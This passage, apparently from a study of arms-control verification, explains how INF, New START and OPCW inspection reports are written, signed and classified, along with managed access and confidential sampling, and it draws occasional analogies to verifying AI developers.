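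So the state has to rely on limiting what the inspector sees. When New START inspectors count warheads, the escort picks the viewing spot, within five metres of the missile's front section, and each inspector gets at most 15 minutes. If the escort has removed the front section from a missile in its silo, each inspector may look at the top of the missile for three minutes to confirm the removal. The warheads are covered, and counting a few covered shapes takes much less than 15 minutes, so the covers probably protect more information than the time limit does. Inspectors may examine the covers, and measure the hard ones, before the escort puts them on. They can then be confident that a cover doesn't hide two warheads, and afterwards they remember the cover's shape rather than the warhead's.

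A chemical plant can't cover everything, but it can limit how many inspectors see a sensitive area. Under the Policy, the team, the plant and the inspected state consult about how much access each inspector should have. They might agree that one inspector will look at a control panel while the others wait outside, so that only one person could remember what it showed.

Most people forget figures and mix up rooms, but experts remember much better. A chemist who sees a reactor's temperature and pressure for a few seconds may be able to work out much of the process, while a layman would remember only some dials. The OPCW can't solve this problem by sending laymen, because they couldn't tell whether the plant was making a weapon.

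## Contents, deadlines and signatures of the inspection report

The inspection report is the only record of a visit that all sides accept. An inspector's notes don't have that standing, because the inspected state has never seen them.

When both sides accept a report, they agree on what the inspectors recorded and what the inspected state answered, though they may still dispute parts of the content. If the escort declares twelve missiles and the inspectors count thirteen, the report contains both numbers. The governments, or the OPCW's Executive Council, decide later whether a discrepancy is a violation or a clerical error.

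### Four hours to finish

INF inspectors finished their report before they left the site. According to the State Department's text of the treaty, the team leader had to give the escort a report in English and Russian within two hours after the inspection ended. The two sides had to finish comments, corrections and signatures within four hours after it ended. By then the team might have been at the base for 29 hours, or 37 if the escort had agreed to the longest extension. At least two inspectors on each team had to speak the other side's language.

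The report had to be factual. It gave the type of inspection, the site's name, the measurements, and the numbers of missiles, missile stages, launchers and pieces of support equipment the inspectors had seen. The team attached the site diagram that the escort had handed over on arrival and any photographs. The inspected state could add written comments. The team leader and one of the escorts signed the report, and each side kept a copy.

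Because the deadline was short, the inspectors were still close to the missiles if the escort disputed a count, and officials in Washington or Moscow had little chance to rewrite the text. But a report written at the end of such a long day could not contain much analysis.

The permanent teams at the factory gates had no last day of inspection, so they wrote a report every month and delivered it within three days of the month's end. It gave the number of vehicles that had left the plant with a declared missile or stage at least as large and heavy as the banned one. It also gave the measurements of the canisters and, if the inspectors had looked inside one, of the missile's stages. At Votkinsk the report was in effect a signed monthly count of SS-25 shipments, although the INF Treaty did not limit the SS-25. The Soviet side revealed little by signing, since it had to declare each shipment to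 the Americans before it reached the gate.

### New START's inspection activity report

New START requires a fuller report, called an inspection activity report. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, it must record both the weapons that the escort declared at the start of the visit and those that the inspectors then observed. The written information that the escort hands over on arrival also becomes part of it.

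The inspection report covers much more than the inspectors can check. At a base for land-based missiles, the escort has to state in writing how many warheads are on each deployed missile. The inspectors then choose one missile and count its warheads. If the numbers match, the inspecting side has one confirmed figure and a signed statement about the other missiles that a later inspection could show to be false.

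Inspectors sometimes find a weapon that the escort did not declare, such as a missile in a silo that is supposed to be empty. They may then count that missile's warheads as well as those on the missile they originally chose, and record the result in the report.

The report also records how the inspection went. The escort and the team leader agree on when the warhead count ended and write down the time, because the 24 hours for the rest of the inspection may run from then. The report can also include complaints about broken rules and replies to them.

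The two governments later added more items through their joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. In a series of agreements that began with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), two concern the report:

- Under an agreement of September 2012, inspectors could seal the containers at the airport that held their radiation detectors, and check the seals with their own equipment. If somebody had tampered with a container, the team leader had to give the escort the data showing this before the team left the country, and attach a copy to the report.
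- Under an agreement of February 2014, the Americans measured how a cover sat on the front of the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, after Russian inspectors had viewed it. The inspectors read two measurements of the distance between the top of the cover and the top of the missile's third-stage motor, and averaged them. The average had to be within 3 centimetres of 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the type of cover.

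The second agreement produced a useful kind of report entry. The Russians could tell from the number that the Americans had fitted the cover the same way as at an earlier demonstration, but they learned almost nothing from it about the warheads underneath.

Under New START, the two sides agree on how long the post-inspection procedures, including the report, will take, whereas the INF Treaty set a four-hour limit. The report has two originals, each in both languages, and each side keeps one.

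### Preliminary findings and the final report

OPCW inspectors write two documents. They prepare the first, the preliminary findings, before they leave, and the second, the final report, afterwards.

Under the *General Rules of Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the team meets officials of the inspected state and the plant's managers after the inspection to review the preliminary findings and try to clear up any ambiguities. The team hands over the findings in writing, with a list of any samples and copies of the written information, data and other material that it plans to take away. The meeting must end within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. The findings follow a standard format, and the template takes up eleven pages in the UK government's guide for British firms (2016).

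The inspectors then have ten days from the inspection to prepare the final report. It may contain only facts relevant to compliance with the Convention, and the inspectors make the final decision on which facts are relevant. The part on how well the inspected state cooperated can include refusals to answer questions. Inspectors may interview anyone who works at the plant with an official of the inspected state present, and the official may object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the team insists, the team puts the question in writing and the state has to reply. If the state still refuses, the team can note the refusal and any reasons the state gave.

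The inspected state receives the final report immediately. The team attaches any written comments the state makes, and the report and comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The report remains confidential.

The final report can include material that was not in the preliminary findings. If a sample went to laboratories abroad, the Secretariat adds their results and details of the equipment and methods they used. The state may therefore see the most damaging evidence only after it has countersigned the preliminary findings. But the signed copy gives it some protection if the account changes later in The Hague. If the team recorded nothing unusual at the plant and the final report contained an alarming observation, the state could produce that copy and ask what had changed.

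The ordinary rules of the three treaties compare as follows:

| | INF Treaty | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 hours for the team's text, 4 hours to finish; monthly at factory gates | When both sides agree | 24 hours for preliminary findings, 10 days for the final report, 30 days to reach the Director-General |
| Main contents | Weapons seen, measurements, photographs, site diagram | The same, plus what the escort declared | Facts relevant to compliance, and how well the state cooperated |
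| Signatures | Team leader and escort | Team leader and escort | Team leader and the state's representative, on the preliminary findings |
| What the inspected state can add | Written comments | Clarifications | Written comments, attached to the final report |
| Who keeps it | Each side | Each side | The OPCW and the inspected state |
| Where an open question goes | The two governments and their joint commission | The two governments and their joint commission | The Director-General, then the Executive Council |

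### The timetable for a challenge inspection

A challenge inspection, which starts with an accusation from another member, may last no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. According to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their usual place of work. The Director-General promptly sends it to the state that made the accusation, the inspected state and the Executive Council. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the final version is due within 30 days.

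The contents also differ. The main report summarises the team's activities and findings in general terms, while the detailed evidence about the suspected violation goes into an appendix that stays inside the Secretariat. The inspectors must also assess how much access they had and whether it was enough to do their job. This brings the report closer to a judgement than an ordinary one, though the judgement is about access. The Executive Council reviews the final report and can also consider whether the accuser abused the right to ask for an inspection.

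The accusing state might not have to wait for any of these documents to learn the findings. If the inspected state has admitted the accusing state's observer, the team must keep the observer informed of the findings throughout the visit, and the observer may contact the accusing state's embassy at any time.

These rules are largely untested. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 24 years. The Secretariat must still be ready for one, and the agenda for the Executive Council's July 2025 meeting includes a report by the Director-General on its readiness (OPCW, 2025).

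### Comments but no deletions

Suppose INF inspectors write that they saw "an SS-20 canister" behind a garage, and the escort wants the sentence removed. The escort could argue that this is a conclusion and that the report has to be factual. The inspectors might agree, and write instead that they saw a canister of a certain length and diameter. Under the protocol, the two sides are to resolve doubts about the facts in the report when they can and record the explanation, which encourages this sort of correction.

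If the inspectors aren't persuaded, the sentence stays in the report. The escort can't cross anything out but can add a comment that the canister is an empty one used for training, so later readers will see both statements. The same is true under New START, where the inspected state may add clarifications and the inspectors may add their own comments.

The escort could also refuse to sign. The INF protocol required a signature from each side and had no procedure for a refusal. Refusing would have broken the rule and probably made the inspecting side more suspicious of the canister. But an unsigned report is weaker evidence, because the other government can deny having accepted it. A team leader might therefore soften a sentence to get a signature, particularly under New START, where no deadline ends the argument.

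Neither treaty defines what the escort's signature means. It can hardly mean agreement with every statement, since the same document may contain the escort's objections. The Chemical Weapons Convention states that the inspected state's representative countersigns the preliminary findings to show that he or she "has taken notice of the contents". A plant manager who fears that signing amounts to a confession can be told that it is closer to acknowledging receipt.

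The inspected state has even less influence over the OPCW's final report, which doesn't need its signature. If its representative refused to countersign the preliminary findings, the inspectors would still have to write the final report within ten days, and they could mention the refusal in the part about cooperation. The inspectors don't need to agree among themselves either, and the team may attach the account of an inspector who observed something different from the rest. This makes sense for a team from several countries. INF and New START inspectors all work for the same government, and the rules for their reports have no such provision.

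An inspected state comes closest to a veto over the report after a challenge inspection, when it can identify information in the draft final report that is unrelated to chemical weapons and that it wants kept inside the Secretariat. The Secretariat must adopt the state's proposals where possible, but uses its own discretion. The inspected state has no such right over the preliminary report, which goes within days to the state that requested the inspection. For that report, the inspected state has to rely on the inspectors, who must take account of the Confidentiality Annex when they write it.

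### When a question stays open

An unresolved ambiguity can cause more trouble later than any other entry in a report. All three treaties first give the escort a chance to explain it. India has made this a duty in its own law. According to a document from its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the officer accompanying OPCW inspectors must give them any clarification needed to remove an ambiguity.

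Under the INF Treaty, the inspecting side decided whether an explanation was good enough. The two governments confirmed this in May 1988, in an agreed minute that obliged the inspected state to take a photograph if the inspecting side believed a doubt remained. They made a stricter rule for missiles about to be destroyed. If an inspector looked inside a canister and still couldn't tell what type of missile it held, the inspected state had to remove the doubt to the inspector's satisfaction. A question in a report would have been little use, because nobody could have examined the missile once it was destroyed.

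In other cases the inspectors took the question home in their report. Under New START, either government can then demand a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission and put the question on its agenda. The commission meets at least twice a year unless both sides agree otherwise, and its work is confidential. Its only members are the two governments, so it can resolve a question only if the inspected state agrees to the answer. The treaty provides no outside judge and sets no deadline for the commission to finish.

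The inspecting side can also go back and look again, but not immediately. A New START team may go directly from one site to inspect another, but it may not reinspect the site it has just left. A new visit to the same base counts as another of the year's 18 inspections, and a government may inspect no more than two operational missile, submarine or bomber bases twice in one year. By the time a second team arrives, the object behind the garage may well have gone, and the first report will be the evidence for it.

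OPCW inspectors put an unresolved question in the final report whether or not the inspected state agrees, along with the state's explanations and copies of any photographs. The Director-General must ask the state to clear up any uncertainty. If any remains, even because the state refused to answer, the Director-General must take it to the Executive Council, as with a suspected breach.

The Council can ask the state to put matters right by a certain date, and in grave and urgent cases it can take the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection, although the Convention urges members to try to resolve their doubts by consulting each other first. But because the report is confidential, the other members may not know of a doubt until the Director-General informs the Council.

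## Information unrelated to the treaty

An OPCW report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, so someone has to decide what is relevant, starting when inspectors collect evidence. A photograph of a valve may also show the dial next to it, and a sales ledger names every customer, including those the inspectors didn't ask about. Inspectors who ignore too much may miss a weapon, but if they record everything, companies and armies will try hard to keep them out.

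### Three kinds of information

The OPCW Policy on Confidentiality sorts information by what it has to do with the Convention:

- Relevant information, which the OPCW needs for its work or which members have to provide. At a pesticide plant, this might be how much the plant made last year of a chemical on one of the Convention's three schedules, the lists of chemicals that the OPCW watches.
- Unrelated information that the inspectors see anyway, either because the state shows it to prove compliance or because it slips out. For example, a manager might unlock a storeroom to show that there are no chemicals in it, and the inspectors would then know about the new packaging machine inside.
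- Unrelated information that the state withholds, such as the design of that machine if the manager leaves a sheet over it.

Inspectors can insist on relevant information, but they must respect a state's refusal to show them unrelated secrets, provided that the state still demonstrates compliance. They may not look for or keep unrelated information. If they come across some by accident, as with the packaging machine, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) forbids them to record it.

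If an unrelated secret gets into a notebook or a photograph anyway, the inspectors may not pass it on, even to the rest of the team, and must return or destroy it. A print is easy to tear up, but instruments are harder to deal with because a secret may be in a residue or a memory chip. The Policy lets the state keep detachable parts that carry unrelated secrets, which could presumably include a filter or a memory card.

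The inspected state can also ask the inspectors to record information unrelated to the treaty. A government falsely accused of making nerve gas in a building might want the report to state that the building is a paint shop, even if it would normally not disclose that.

### Who decides what is relevant

The state can first tell the inspectors which equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and it can propose protections at any stage. The team must consider these proposals. But once the inspectors have a fact and insist that it is relevant, the state can't keep it out of the preliminary findings. The state therefore has most of its influence before the inspectors see something.

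The argument for giving inspectors the final decision is roughly that someone has to sort the information before the team leaves, that the state can't do it because it has an interest in the result, and that inspectors have no such interest and the state loses little if they make a mistake. Some of these claims are stronger than others.

It is hard for inspectors to tell on the spot which information is unrelated to the treaty, and the Policy acknowledges that the answer depends heavily on the circumstances. A customer's name may seem irrelevant until another country's records show that the customer never received the delivery. If the inspectors have destroyed their note by then, nobody in The Hague can make the connection. The Convention's definition of a weapon makes the sorting harder, because it depends on what the owner intends to do with a chemical, and almost anything about a business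 could be a clue to that.

The Policy ties relevance to the inspectors' mandate. A team sent to check the output of one chemical has no reason to investigate the company's other products, but it might notice something suspicious about one of them. It seems the team would not have to disregard the observation, because the Director-General has to inform the Executive Council of facts that suggest a breach, and evidence of a breach can hardly be unrelated to the Convention. A state with something to hide would certainly argue, on a strict reading, that the observation lies outside the mandate and has to be disregarded.

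The strongest claim is that the state can't be the judge of what is unrelated to the treaty. A company with a valuable recipe and a company with a secret stock of nerve agent would both say that the contents of a tank were a trade secret. A state with a veto would most want to exclude the evidence that mattered. The Policy forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal non-compliance, but that wouldn't deter a guilty state.

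Inspectors are more disinterested, but not completely. They have no commercial stake in the information, and they aren't allowed to tell their own governments what they learn. But they probably lean towards including too much. An inspector who leaves out a fact that later turns out to be important will look careless, while one who includes an unnecessary customer list will at worst get a complaint. Their duty to work in the least intrusive way encourages them to include less, as does the debriefing, where the state can dispute each item. No neutral party on the site can settle these disputes, and an appeal to one elsewhere would probably take longer than the inspection.

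How much the inspected state loses from a mistake depends on who receives the information. The OPCW must keep it confidential, and the state has a copy, so it knows what was taken. Under New START, the same rule would have let officers of a rival government decide which Russian or American secrets they needed to take home. That is presumably one reason the American and Russian negotiators left so little to the inspectors' judgement.

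On balance, the OPCW's rule seems right for most chemical companies' secrets. It is less reassuring for the owner of a secret so valuable that a single mistake would be a disaster. That owner would do better to keep the secret out of sight.

### Managed access in a challenge inspection

The Convention's most detailed rules on what a state may keep inspectors from seeing apply to challenge inspections. They are in Part X of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. Suppose a government laboratory is developing a secret radar-absorbing paint, and a neighbouring state accuses the laboratory of making nerve agent in one of its buildings.

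The laboratory has some time to prepare. At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, its government learns which site they want to see. If the government doesn't accept the boundary the accuser drew around the site, it can propose a different one. It has up to 36 hours after the inspectors land to bring them to the boundary, and negotiations over where it lies can last another 72 hours. It must let them inside within 108 hours (four and a half days) of their landing.

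A guilty laboratory would try to remove evidence before the inspectors enter, so the rules make it difficult to take anything large off the site. Within 12 hours of the team's landing, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves. When the inspectors reach the boundary, they take over, photographing and filming the exits. They may also inspect departing vehicles, but they may not search people or their private cars. It would therefore be hard to drive away with a chemical reactor but easy to leave with a notebook in a coat pocket. Anyone adapting these rules to computer files would have to change the exemption for people and private cars.

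Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the state over what each of them may see. The state has to allow as much access as it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches, and the team has to start with the least intrusive methods it thinks acceptable. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, log off computers, and switch off gauges. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

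Logging off the computers at a paint laboratory would hide the formula but still let inspectors examine the tanks, pipes and ventilation, whereas at an AI developer they would see only rows of identical machines.

The state can also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of the buildings to visit. If they may pick any 8 of 40 similar stores, an innocent state can keep the other 32 closed. A state that has hidden nerve agent in one store has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered. If it has used five stores, the chance that the inspectors open at least one of them is about 69 per cent. Sampling is therefore more likely to detect a large stockpile spread over several stores than a small one kept in a single store.

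If the state covers an object or closes a room, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the object or room is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it could lift one corner of a sheet or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The laboratory might refuse to uncover its paint-spraying machine but let the inspectors wipe the floor around it and test the wipe for nerve agent, which would give them the information they came for while revealing very little about the paint.

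"Reasonable" is vague, and nobody on the site can force the state to lift the sheet. The inspectors can only report how much access they had and whether it was enough. Both a guilty state and an innocent one with a real secret will refuse some requests, so the inspectors can learn more from what the state offers instead. If it also refuses the corner of the sheet, the doorway and the wipe, the paint becomes a less convincing explanation.

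### What a sample gives away

Inspectors who suspect that a tank contains nerve agent want to know only whether it does. But a sample from the tank also contains solvents, impurities and perhaps traces of catalyst, which a good chemist could use to work out how the company makes its product. Samples pose a further risk that photographs don't, because a laboratory can analyse what is left of a sample years later with better instruments, while a print shows only what the camera recorded.

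The Federation of American Scientists has published the Convention's general rules, which protect unrelated information mainly by keeping the work on site. Plant staff normally take the sample, though both sides can agree in advance that the inspectors may do it. The inspectors can analyse it with their own approved equipment or ask to have it analysed in front of them. The state may watch the analysis and, if it has kept part of the sample, check the result itself.

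The usual instrument is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and different chemicals take different times to come out. The spectrometer breaks the molecules into electrically charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Each chemical has a characteristic pattern of masses, so a computer can identify the chemical by comparing its pattern with a library of known ones.

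An ordinary analysis would list everything that the computer could recognise. OPCW inspectors can instead use AMDIS, software developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a "blinded" mode. It compares the patterns only with a library of chemicals relevant to the Convention and shows the operator only the matches, so the operator doesn't see the solvent or the catalyst. The rules for challenge inspections expressly allow the inspected state to limit analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products.

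With this method, the software can't report a chemical that isn't in the library. Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, were not added to the schedules until 2020. Before then, a limit to scheduled chemicals would have excluded them. Yet they have always counted as chemical weapons, because the Convention's definition covers any toxic chemical without a permitted purpose. The limit therefore protects the company, but it also keeps inspectors from finding some chemicals that the treaty bans. The OPCW can reduce this gap by adding chemicals to its library, but only those it knows about.

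The company also has to trust the instrument. The spectrometer records everything in the sample before the software hides most of it, so the full data may still be on a drive. The Policy's rule about detachable parts would help, since the drive could stay at the plant.

If analysis on site doesn't settle the matter, the inspectors may send samples to at least two approved laboratories. The Policy states that this could reveal unrelated secrets, and it requires the laboratories to sign secrecy agreements. The Secretariat keeps track of the samples and tells the state when a laboratory has destroyed or returned what was left. Only the results relevant to compliance go into the final report, but by then the laboratories have already handled the samples, possibly in countries whose companies compete with the plant that produced them.

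The United States decided that this was too great a risk. When the Senate consented to ratification in April 1997, it required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. Samples from American plants can still go to approved laboratories in the United States.

American companies no doubt welcomed this condition, and approved laboratories have to meet the OPCW's standards wherever they are. But the condition is hard to reconcile with the Convention, under which the inspection team decides whether a sample should travel and the Director-General selects the laboratories. Members can't make reservations to the Convention's articles, but they can make reservations to its annexes that don't defeat its purpose. The sampling rules are in an annex, so American lawyers can argue that the condition is allowed.

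The greater harm is to other countries' confidence. If two American laboratories found nothing after a challenge inspection of an American site, the accuser might not believe them. Washington would probably be just as suspicious if Russian laboratories cleared a Russian site. Any other member could reasonably ask for the same privilege.

### A tape measure instead of a judgement

Missile inspectors hardly ever have to argue about relevance. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets sizes below which an object can't be of interest, and everything smaller stays closed. The sizes differ between the two countries:

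| Inspection site | In the United States (metres) | In Russia (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile bases | 7.0 long, 1.68 in diameter | 19.5 long, 1.95 in diameter |
| Submarine bases | 7.0 long, 2.1 in diameter | 12.1 long, 1.80 in diameter |
| Air bases | 20.0 long, 41.0 wide, 5.0 high | 49.0 long, 50.0 wide, 13.0 high |

A standard 40-foot shipping container is about 12.2 metres long and 2.4 metres wide. Russian inspectors could look into one at either kind of American missile base. American inspectors could look into one at a Russian submarine base, where the minimum length for inspection is about 11.7 metres (97 per cent of the agreed figure), but not at a Russian base for land-based missiles.

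The sizes come from the weapons that each country has, although the difference looks unfair to the Americans. Seven metres is much too short for a complete long-range missile, so the American figure probably describes only a first stage. The American bomber figures don't match any one aircraft. They seem to combine the length and height of the B-2 with the wingspan of the B-1, so that a building has to be big enough for the smaller bomber in each dimension. The sizes change if necessary when either country introduces a new type of weapon or retires an old one.

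When an object is large, the escort first uncovers part of it, and the inspectors look and measure again. The escort uncovers the rest only if they still can't tell what it is. At a building, the inspectors start with the doors. If no door is big enough for a missile, they may not go in. If one is, they measure the outside of the building, look inside, and repeat the procedure for any closed room they find. Submarine missiles travel in long containers called loading tubes, and the team leader can ask no more than once a year to have one missile taken out of its tube.

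The older treaties worked in much the same way. According to the US State Department's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*, START I exempted an object from further inspection if measurement showed that it was too small. Under the INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, inspectors could only measure a small container from outside. If the container was big enough for a banned missile but the escort declared that there wasn't one in it, the inspectors could weigh it or look inside. Weighing a container can show that it is too light to hold a missile without revealing what it does hold. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes a similar size rule for traffic at the Hercules plant in Utah, where thirty Soviet inspectors arrived in June 1988 and checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to carry a banned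 missile.

With a size limit, nobody has to decide during an inspection whether something is relevant. The governments agreed on the limit years earlier, before either knew which crates they would argue about. Inspectors can't stretch the rule out of curiosity, and escorts can't cite secrecy to keep a large crate closed.

But a cheat who knows the limit also knows exactly what the inspectors may not open. A 15-metre crate at a Russian land-based missile base might hold part of a missile, and the American team would not be allowed to open it. The negotiators could accept this because the weapons they were counting are very large, and a missile in pieces can't be launched until it is assembled. A size limit would have been useless to the OPCW, since a lethal quantity of nerve agent fits in a cupboard, and it would be just as useless against a copy of a model's weights on a pocket-sized drive.

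## The three OPCW classification levels

The OPCW's Technical Secretariat in The Hague holds what inspectors bring back from chemical plants, along with the declarations governments submit each year about their chemicals and plants. It has to protect all of this from spies, thieves and competitors while keeping it available to its own staff and sometimes to other governments. The OPCW therefore sorts its confidential information into three levels and guards the top one most strictly.

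The OPCW Confidentiality Annex makes information confidential if the state it came from says so, and the state doesn't have to justify this. The Director-General can also decide that information is confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the Convention. To choose a level, a state is supposed to consider how much damage a leak could do and how much somebody else could gain from it. A customer list, for example, might be very valuable to one competitor even if almost nobody else would find it interesting.

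### The test for each level

Part V of the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality sets the tests and gives examples:

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | "Would be prejudicial" to the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, a company, a government body or a citizen | General reports on the results of inspections, information that all members receive, routine confidential letters, less sensitive internal papers |
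| OPCW Protected | "May cause substantial damage" to any of these | Inspection reports, plans for coming inspections, unpublished information about production processes, general information about sales and costs |
| OPCW Highly Protected | "Would cause serious damage" to the Convention or its aims, or to the same interests in matters of national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and laboratory results, process flow diagrams, photographs and plans of the site, exact process data, detailed customer lists with the quantities sold |

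The test for Protected requires only that a leak "may" cause damage, while the tests for the other two levels require that it "would". On a literal reading, information belongs one level below the top if leaking it might, but wouldn't necessarily, cause serious damage. The Policy doesn't define "substantial" or "serious", so two governments could easily mark the same diagram differently.

Declarations appear among the examples at all three levels because each state decides how sensitive its own are. Commercial secrets can be classified at the top level on the same terms as military ones, and no higher level exists for secrets whose loss would be catastrophic.

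The prefix "OPCW" distinguishes these levels from the classifications governments use for their own secrets. Information below Restricted is unclassified, but the OPCW and its members must still protect it until someone clears it for release.

### Who chooses the level

A state chooses the level of whatever it supplies. The Policy's examples don't limit that choice. If a state sends a document that looks confidential but has no marking, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and promptly asks the state to confirm, change or remove it.

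When Secretariat staff write a document, the author sets a provisional level and the Director-General, or a delegate, makes the final decision. Normally the document's level must be at least as high as that of its most secret source. A three-page memo that uses one Highly Protected figure is therefore Highly Protected, unless the state that supplied the figure agrees that the memo is less sensitive. A document can also deserve a higher level than any of its sources. For example, a plant's monthly delivery figures might be harmless individually, but a table of them all might show when the company is about to change its product.

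During an inspection, the state can set a classification level on the spot, with immediate effect. If it hasn't set one, every inspector must treat sensitive information as Highly Protected until the state says otherwise. The same default covers sensitive information unrelated to the Convention that inspectors come across by accident. A secret diagram is therefore protected even if the plant manager forgets to mention that it is secret. The drafters probably wanted this default because inspectors can't always tell which number on a control panel is valuable.

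A classification has no end date unless the state that supplied the information sets one. Nobody may lower or remove the level without that state's written consent. Senior Secretariat staff can ask for a lower level if their work clearly requires it, and so can another member that holds the information, but the state can refuse. The Director-General can change the level of documents that the Secretariat wrote, but needs a state's written consent to declassify one if information about that state influenced its level. A plant's flow diagrams could therefore stay Highly Protected after the company had gone bankrupt and the plant had been torn down, because no official had written to release them.

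### How to guard a document and who may read it

The classification level determines how carefully staff must guard a document. Who may read it depends on "need to know", meaning that a person must need the information for a particular task. The Policy gives nobody access because of rank, so a department head who often handles Highly Protected papers has no right to see a particular photograph out of curiosity, but a junior analyst checking the output of the plant it shows might have to see it. The Director-General makes the final decision on who needs what information.

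The level affects how formal the permission has to be. For Highly Protected information, a staff member needs written authorisation for the specific case. The Secretariat must also tell a state at least 30 days before it gives an employee access to confidential information about that state's territory. For inspectors, the notice that proposes them for the job serves as this notice.

Every confidential document must show the classification level of its most sensitive part. Its author may mark paragraphs separately, so that staff can circulate the less sensitive ones. As far as the work allows, the Secretariat files information about a plant under a code instead of its name, so someone who stole a single folder might not know whose plant it described.

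Staff must log who has had access to each item, with the date and time. On computers, each person logs in individually, and the Secretariat regularly audits the records. For Highly Protected items, the Secretariat must also know who has the document at any moment.

Staff may copy a Highly Protected document only with the recorded consent of an authorised senior colleague other than the person copying it, or under a standing order that covers the case. They record how many copies they make and number each one. They return spare copies to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them and records this. If a copy leaked, its number would presumably show who had held it.

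### Secrets that every member receives

Even Highly Protected information may have to go to all the OPCW's member governments. The Confidentiality Annex requires the Secretariat to give every member the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying. This data consists of the initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the Convention requires all members to receive. Under the Policy, each member has an unconditional need to know this information.

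A state can choose how carefully other governments must guard its declaration, but it can't choose whether they see it. Otherwise, it could hide the declaration from them by giving it the top classification level.

Photographs and customer lists from an inspection don't routinely go to other members. If a member needs a particular item, for instance to settle a dispute, the Director-General or one senior delegate must generally approve its release, with the agreement of the state concerned.

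Guidance for national officials from the OPCW (2008) described a formal procedure for handing over classified documents. An accredited representative made an appointment at the headquarters, where two staff members checked the visitor's identity card. Governments were asked not to send classified papers by e-mail, courier or ordinary fax. When a document was ready for collection, the Secretariat sent a fax saying that "a document" was available, leaving out the title if that was also secret. Each country got one copy of a confidential meeting paper, and Secretariat staff were not allowed to make extra copies for it.

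This must have been awkward for a small country without an office in The Hague. The OPCW (2010) meant its public summary of the 2008 inspection work to be especially useful to such countries. Members also discuss classified matters in closed meetings. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's conferences, mentions classified sessions about the countries that had missed the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons.

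A government that holds a classified document must protect it at least as well as comparable secrets of its own. If the OPCW asks, the government must explain how it handles the information and name the people who have received it. At their first Review Conference, in 2003, OPCW members noted that only 44 governments had supplied these details, although the Convention already had 143 members in 2001. A state that marks its declaration Highly Protected therefore relies on many governments whose precautions it may know nothing about.

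### Papers that never leave the plant

Keeping a company's most sensitive papers at the plant probably protects them better than any classification level. Paragraph 4.3 of Part V allows this for flow diagrams, site photographs, exact process data, customer lists and the results of on-site analysis, which inspectors may then use only during an inspection. The Policy expects this to be possible in most inspections.

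The Secretariat doesn't classify such papers because they never reach The Hague. On site, the inspectors must still treat them as at least Highly Protected. The plant keeps them locked up, if possible to the Secretariat's own minimum standards. Where possible, the facility agreement, which the OPCW and a state negotiate for inspections at a particular plant, should specify the level in advance.

Paragraph 4.3 doesn't cover samples or the results from outside laboratories, because they come under a separate item in the list of examples. Inspectors can use a flow diagram just as well in a locked room at the plant as in The Hague, but a sample may need a better laboratory than they can bring.

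This arrangement makes verification harder. An analyst in The Hague can't compare the diagrams of two plants if they are kept in cabinets in different countries. If a suspicion arises two years later, somebody has to go back to the suspect's building to look at the evidence. The inspectors can still take home their conclusion, for example that the pipework matched the declared process, but other people have to accept it without seeing the evidence.

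Keeping files on site would appeal to AI developers, because a file that stays in their building can't leak from someone else's. Governments have accepted OPCW inspections on those terms, but the files were papers that a trained inspector could read and understand on the spot.

### A photograph of a control room

Suppose a plant has declared that it made 40 tonnes of a scheduled chemical last year. The inspectors ask for a photograph of the control room because a counter there shows the year's output. The manager first covers a panel for an unrelated process. A plant employee then takes the picture, and the inspectors check that they can read the counter.

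The official accompanying the inspectors says the photograph is Highly Protected. If the official had said nothing, the inspectors would have had to treat it as Highly Protected anyway. The state could also have chosen a lower level, perhaps because the control room is a standard model that anyone can see in the manufacturer's brochure.

If the counter shows 40 tonnes, the inspectors can leave the photograph in the locked cabinet at the plant and report that the reading agreed with the declaration. If it shows 60 tonnes and the manager's explanation doesn't convince them, they will want to take the photograph with them for the final report.

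In The Hague, staff mark the printed photograph Highly Protected, add a code for the plant, and start its log. Attaching the photograph to an inspection report that would otherwise be Protected makes the whole report Highly Protected, though the author can mark the other paragraphs at a lower level. A chemist who wants a second print for a colleague needs a senior person's approval and must show that the colleague needs it.

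If a journalist asked for the picture, the state would first have to agree in writing to declassify it. Even then, declassified information about a state can't be published unless the state requests or consents to publication.

The Executive Council might instead want to show the picture to the United Nations Security Council. The Director-General would draft a proposal, if possible with a less revealing version of the picture, perhaps one cropped to the counter. The proposal could include conditions, such as letting the diplomats see the picture only on a screen during the meeting. The Executive Council would then decide.

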